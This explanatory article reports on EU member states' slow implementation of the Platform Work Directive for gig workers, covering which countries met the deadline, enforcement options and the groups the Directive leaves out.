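The day after the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline* that 23 of the 27 member states had missed it. Haász (2026) lists the four that met it as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Both reports rely on a count by EUobserver. Lithuania is the least certain of the four, because Simet and Bacciarelli had named only the other three on 1 December. *Should algorithms dictate the price for gig workers?* (Savickas, 2026) reported that Lithuania's government was still divided in June over whether a human or an algorithm should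 set the price of a ride or delivery.

Haász reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have implemented parts of the Directive, and that about ten states have finished consultations or published plans. But eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the start of December, and France's labour minister had said France would be late.

Until a country passes a law implementing the Directive, a courier there generally can't rely on it against a private company, though courts should interpret existing law in line with it where they can. The GDPR still applies. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can also take them to court. Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing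 a directive that protects whistleblowers.

According to Thoughts of European's blog post *Zero for 27* (2026), no government voted against the Directive when it was adopted in October 2024, though Germany abstained because its coalition was split. Platforms have long objected to the presumption of employment, arguing that many couriers value choosing their own hours and could lose work if they became employees, and some couriers would agree. This objection does not apply to the rules on explanations and human review, most of which cover couriers whether or not they are employees. Unions worry that some governments will use the new law to weaken existing protections, although the Directive forbids using it as grounds to do so.

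Even fully implemented, the Directive would leave out many of the people algorithms manage. Couriers hired through a subcontractor must get the same protection as those the platform engages directly, but moderators in India or Kenya get none, because the Directive covers only work performed in the EU. Freelancers who count as business users have no right to a review under Article 11. Wang explains that they fall under a separate EU regulation, which requires platforms to disclose their main ranking criteria and offer a complaints procedure, but lets platforms withhold details that would help people manipulate the ranking. The International Labour Organization adopted a convention on platform work in June 2026 that could extend protection beyond Europe, but no country had ratified it by early November.
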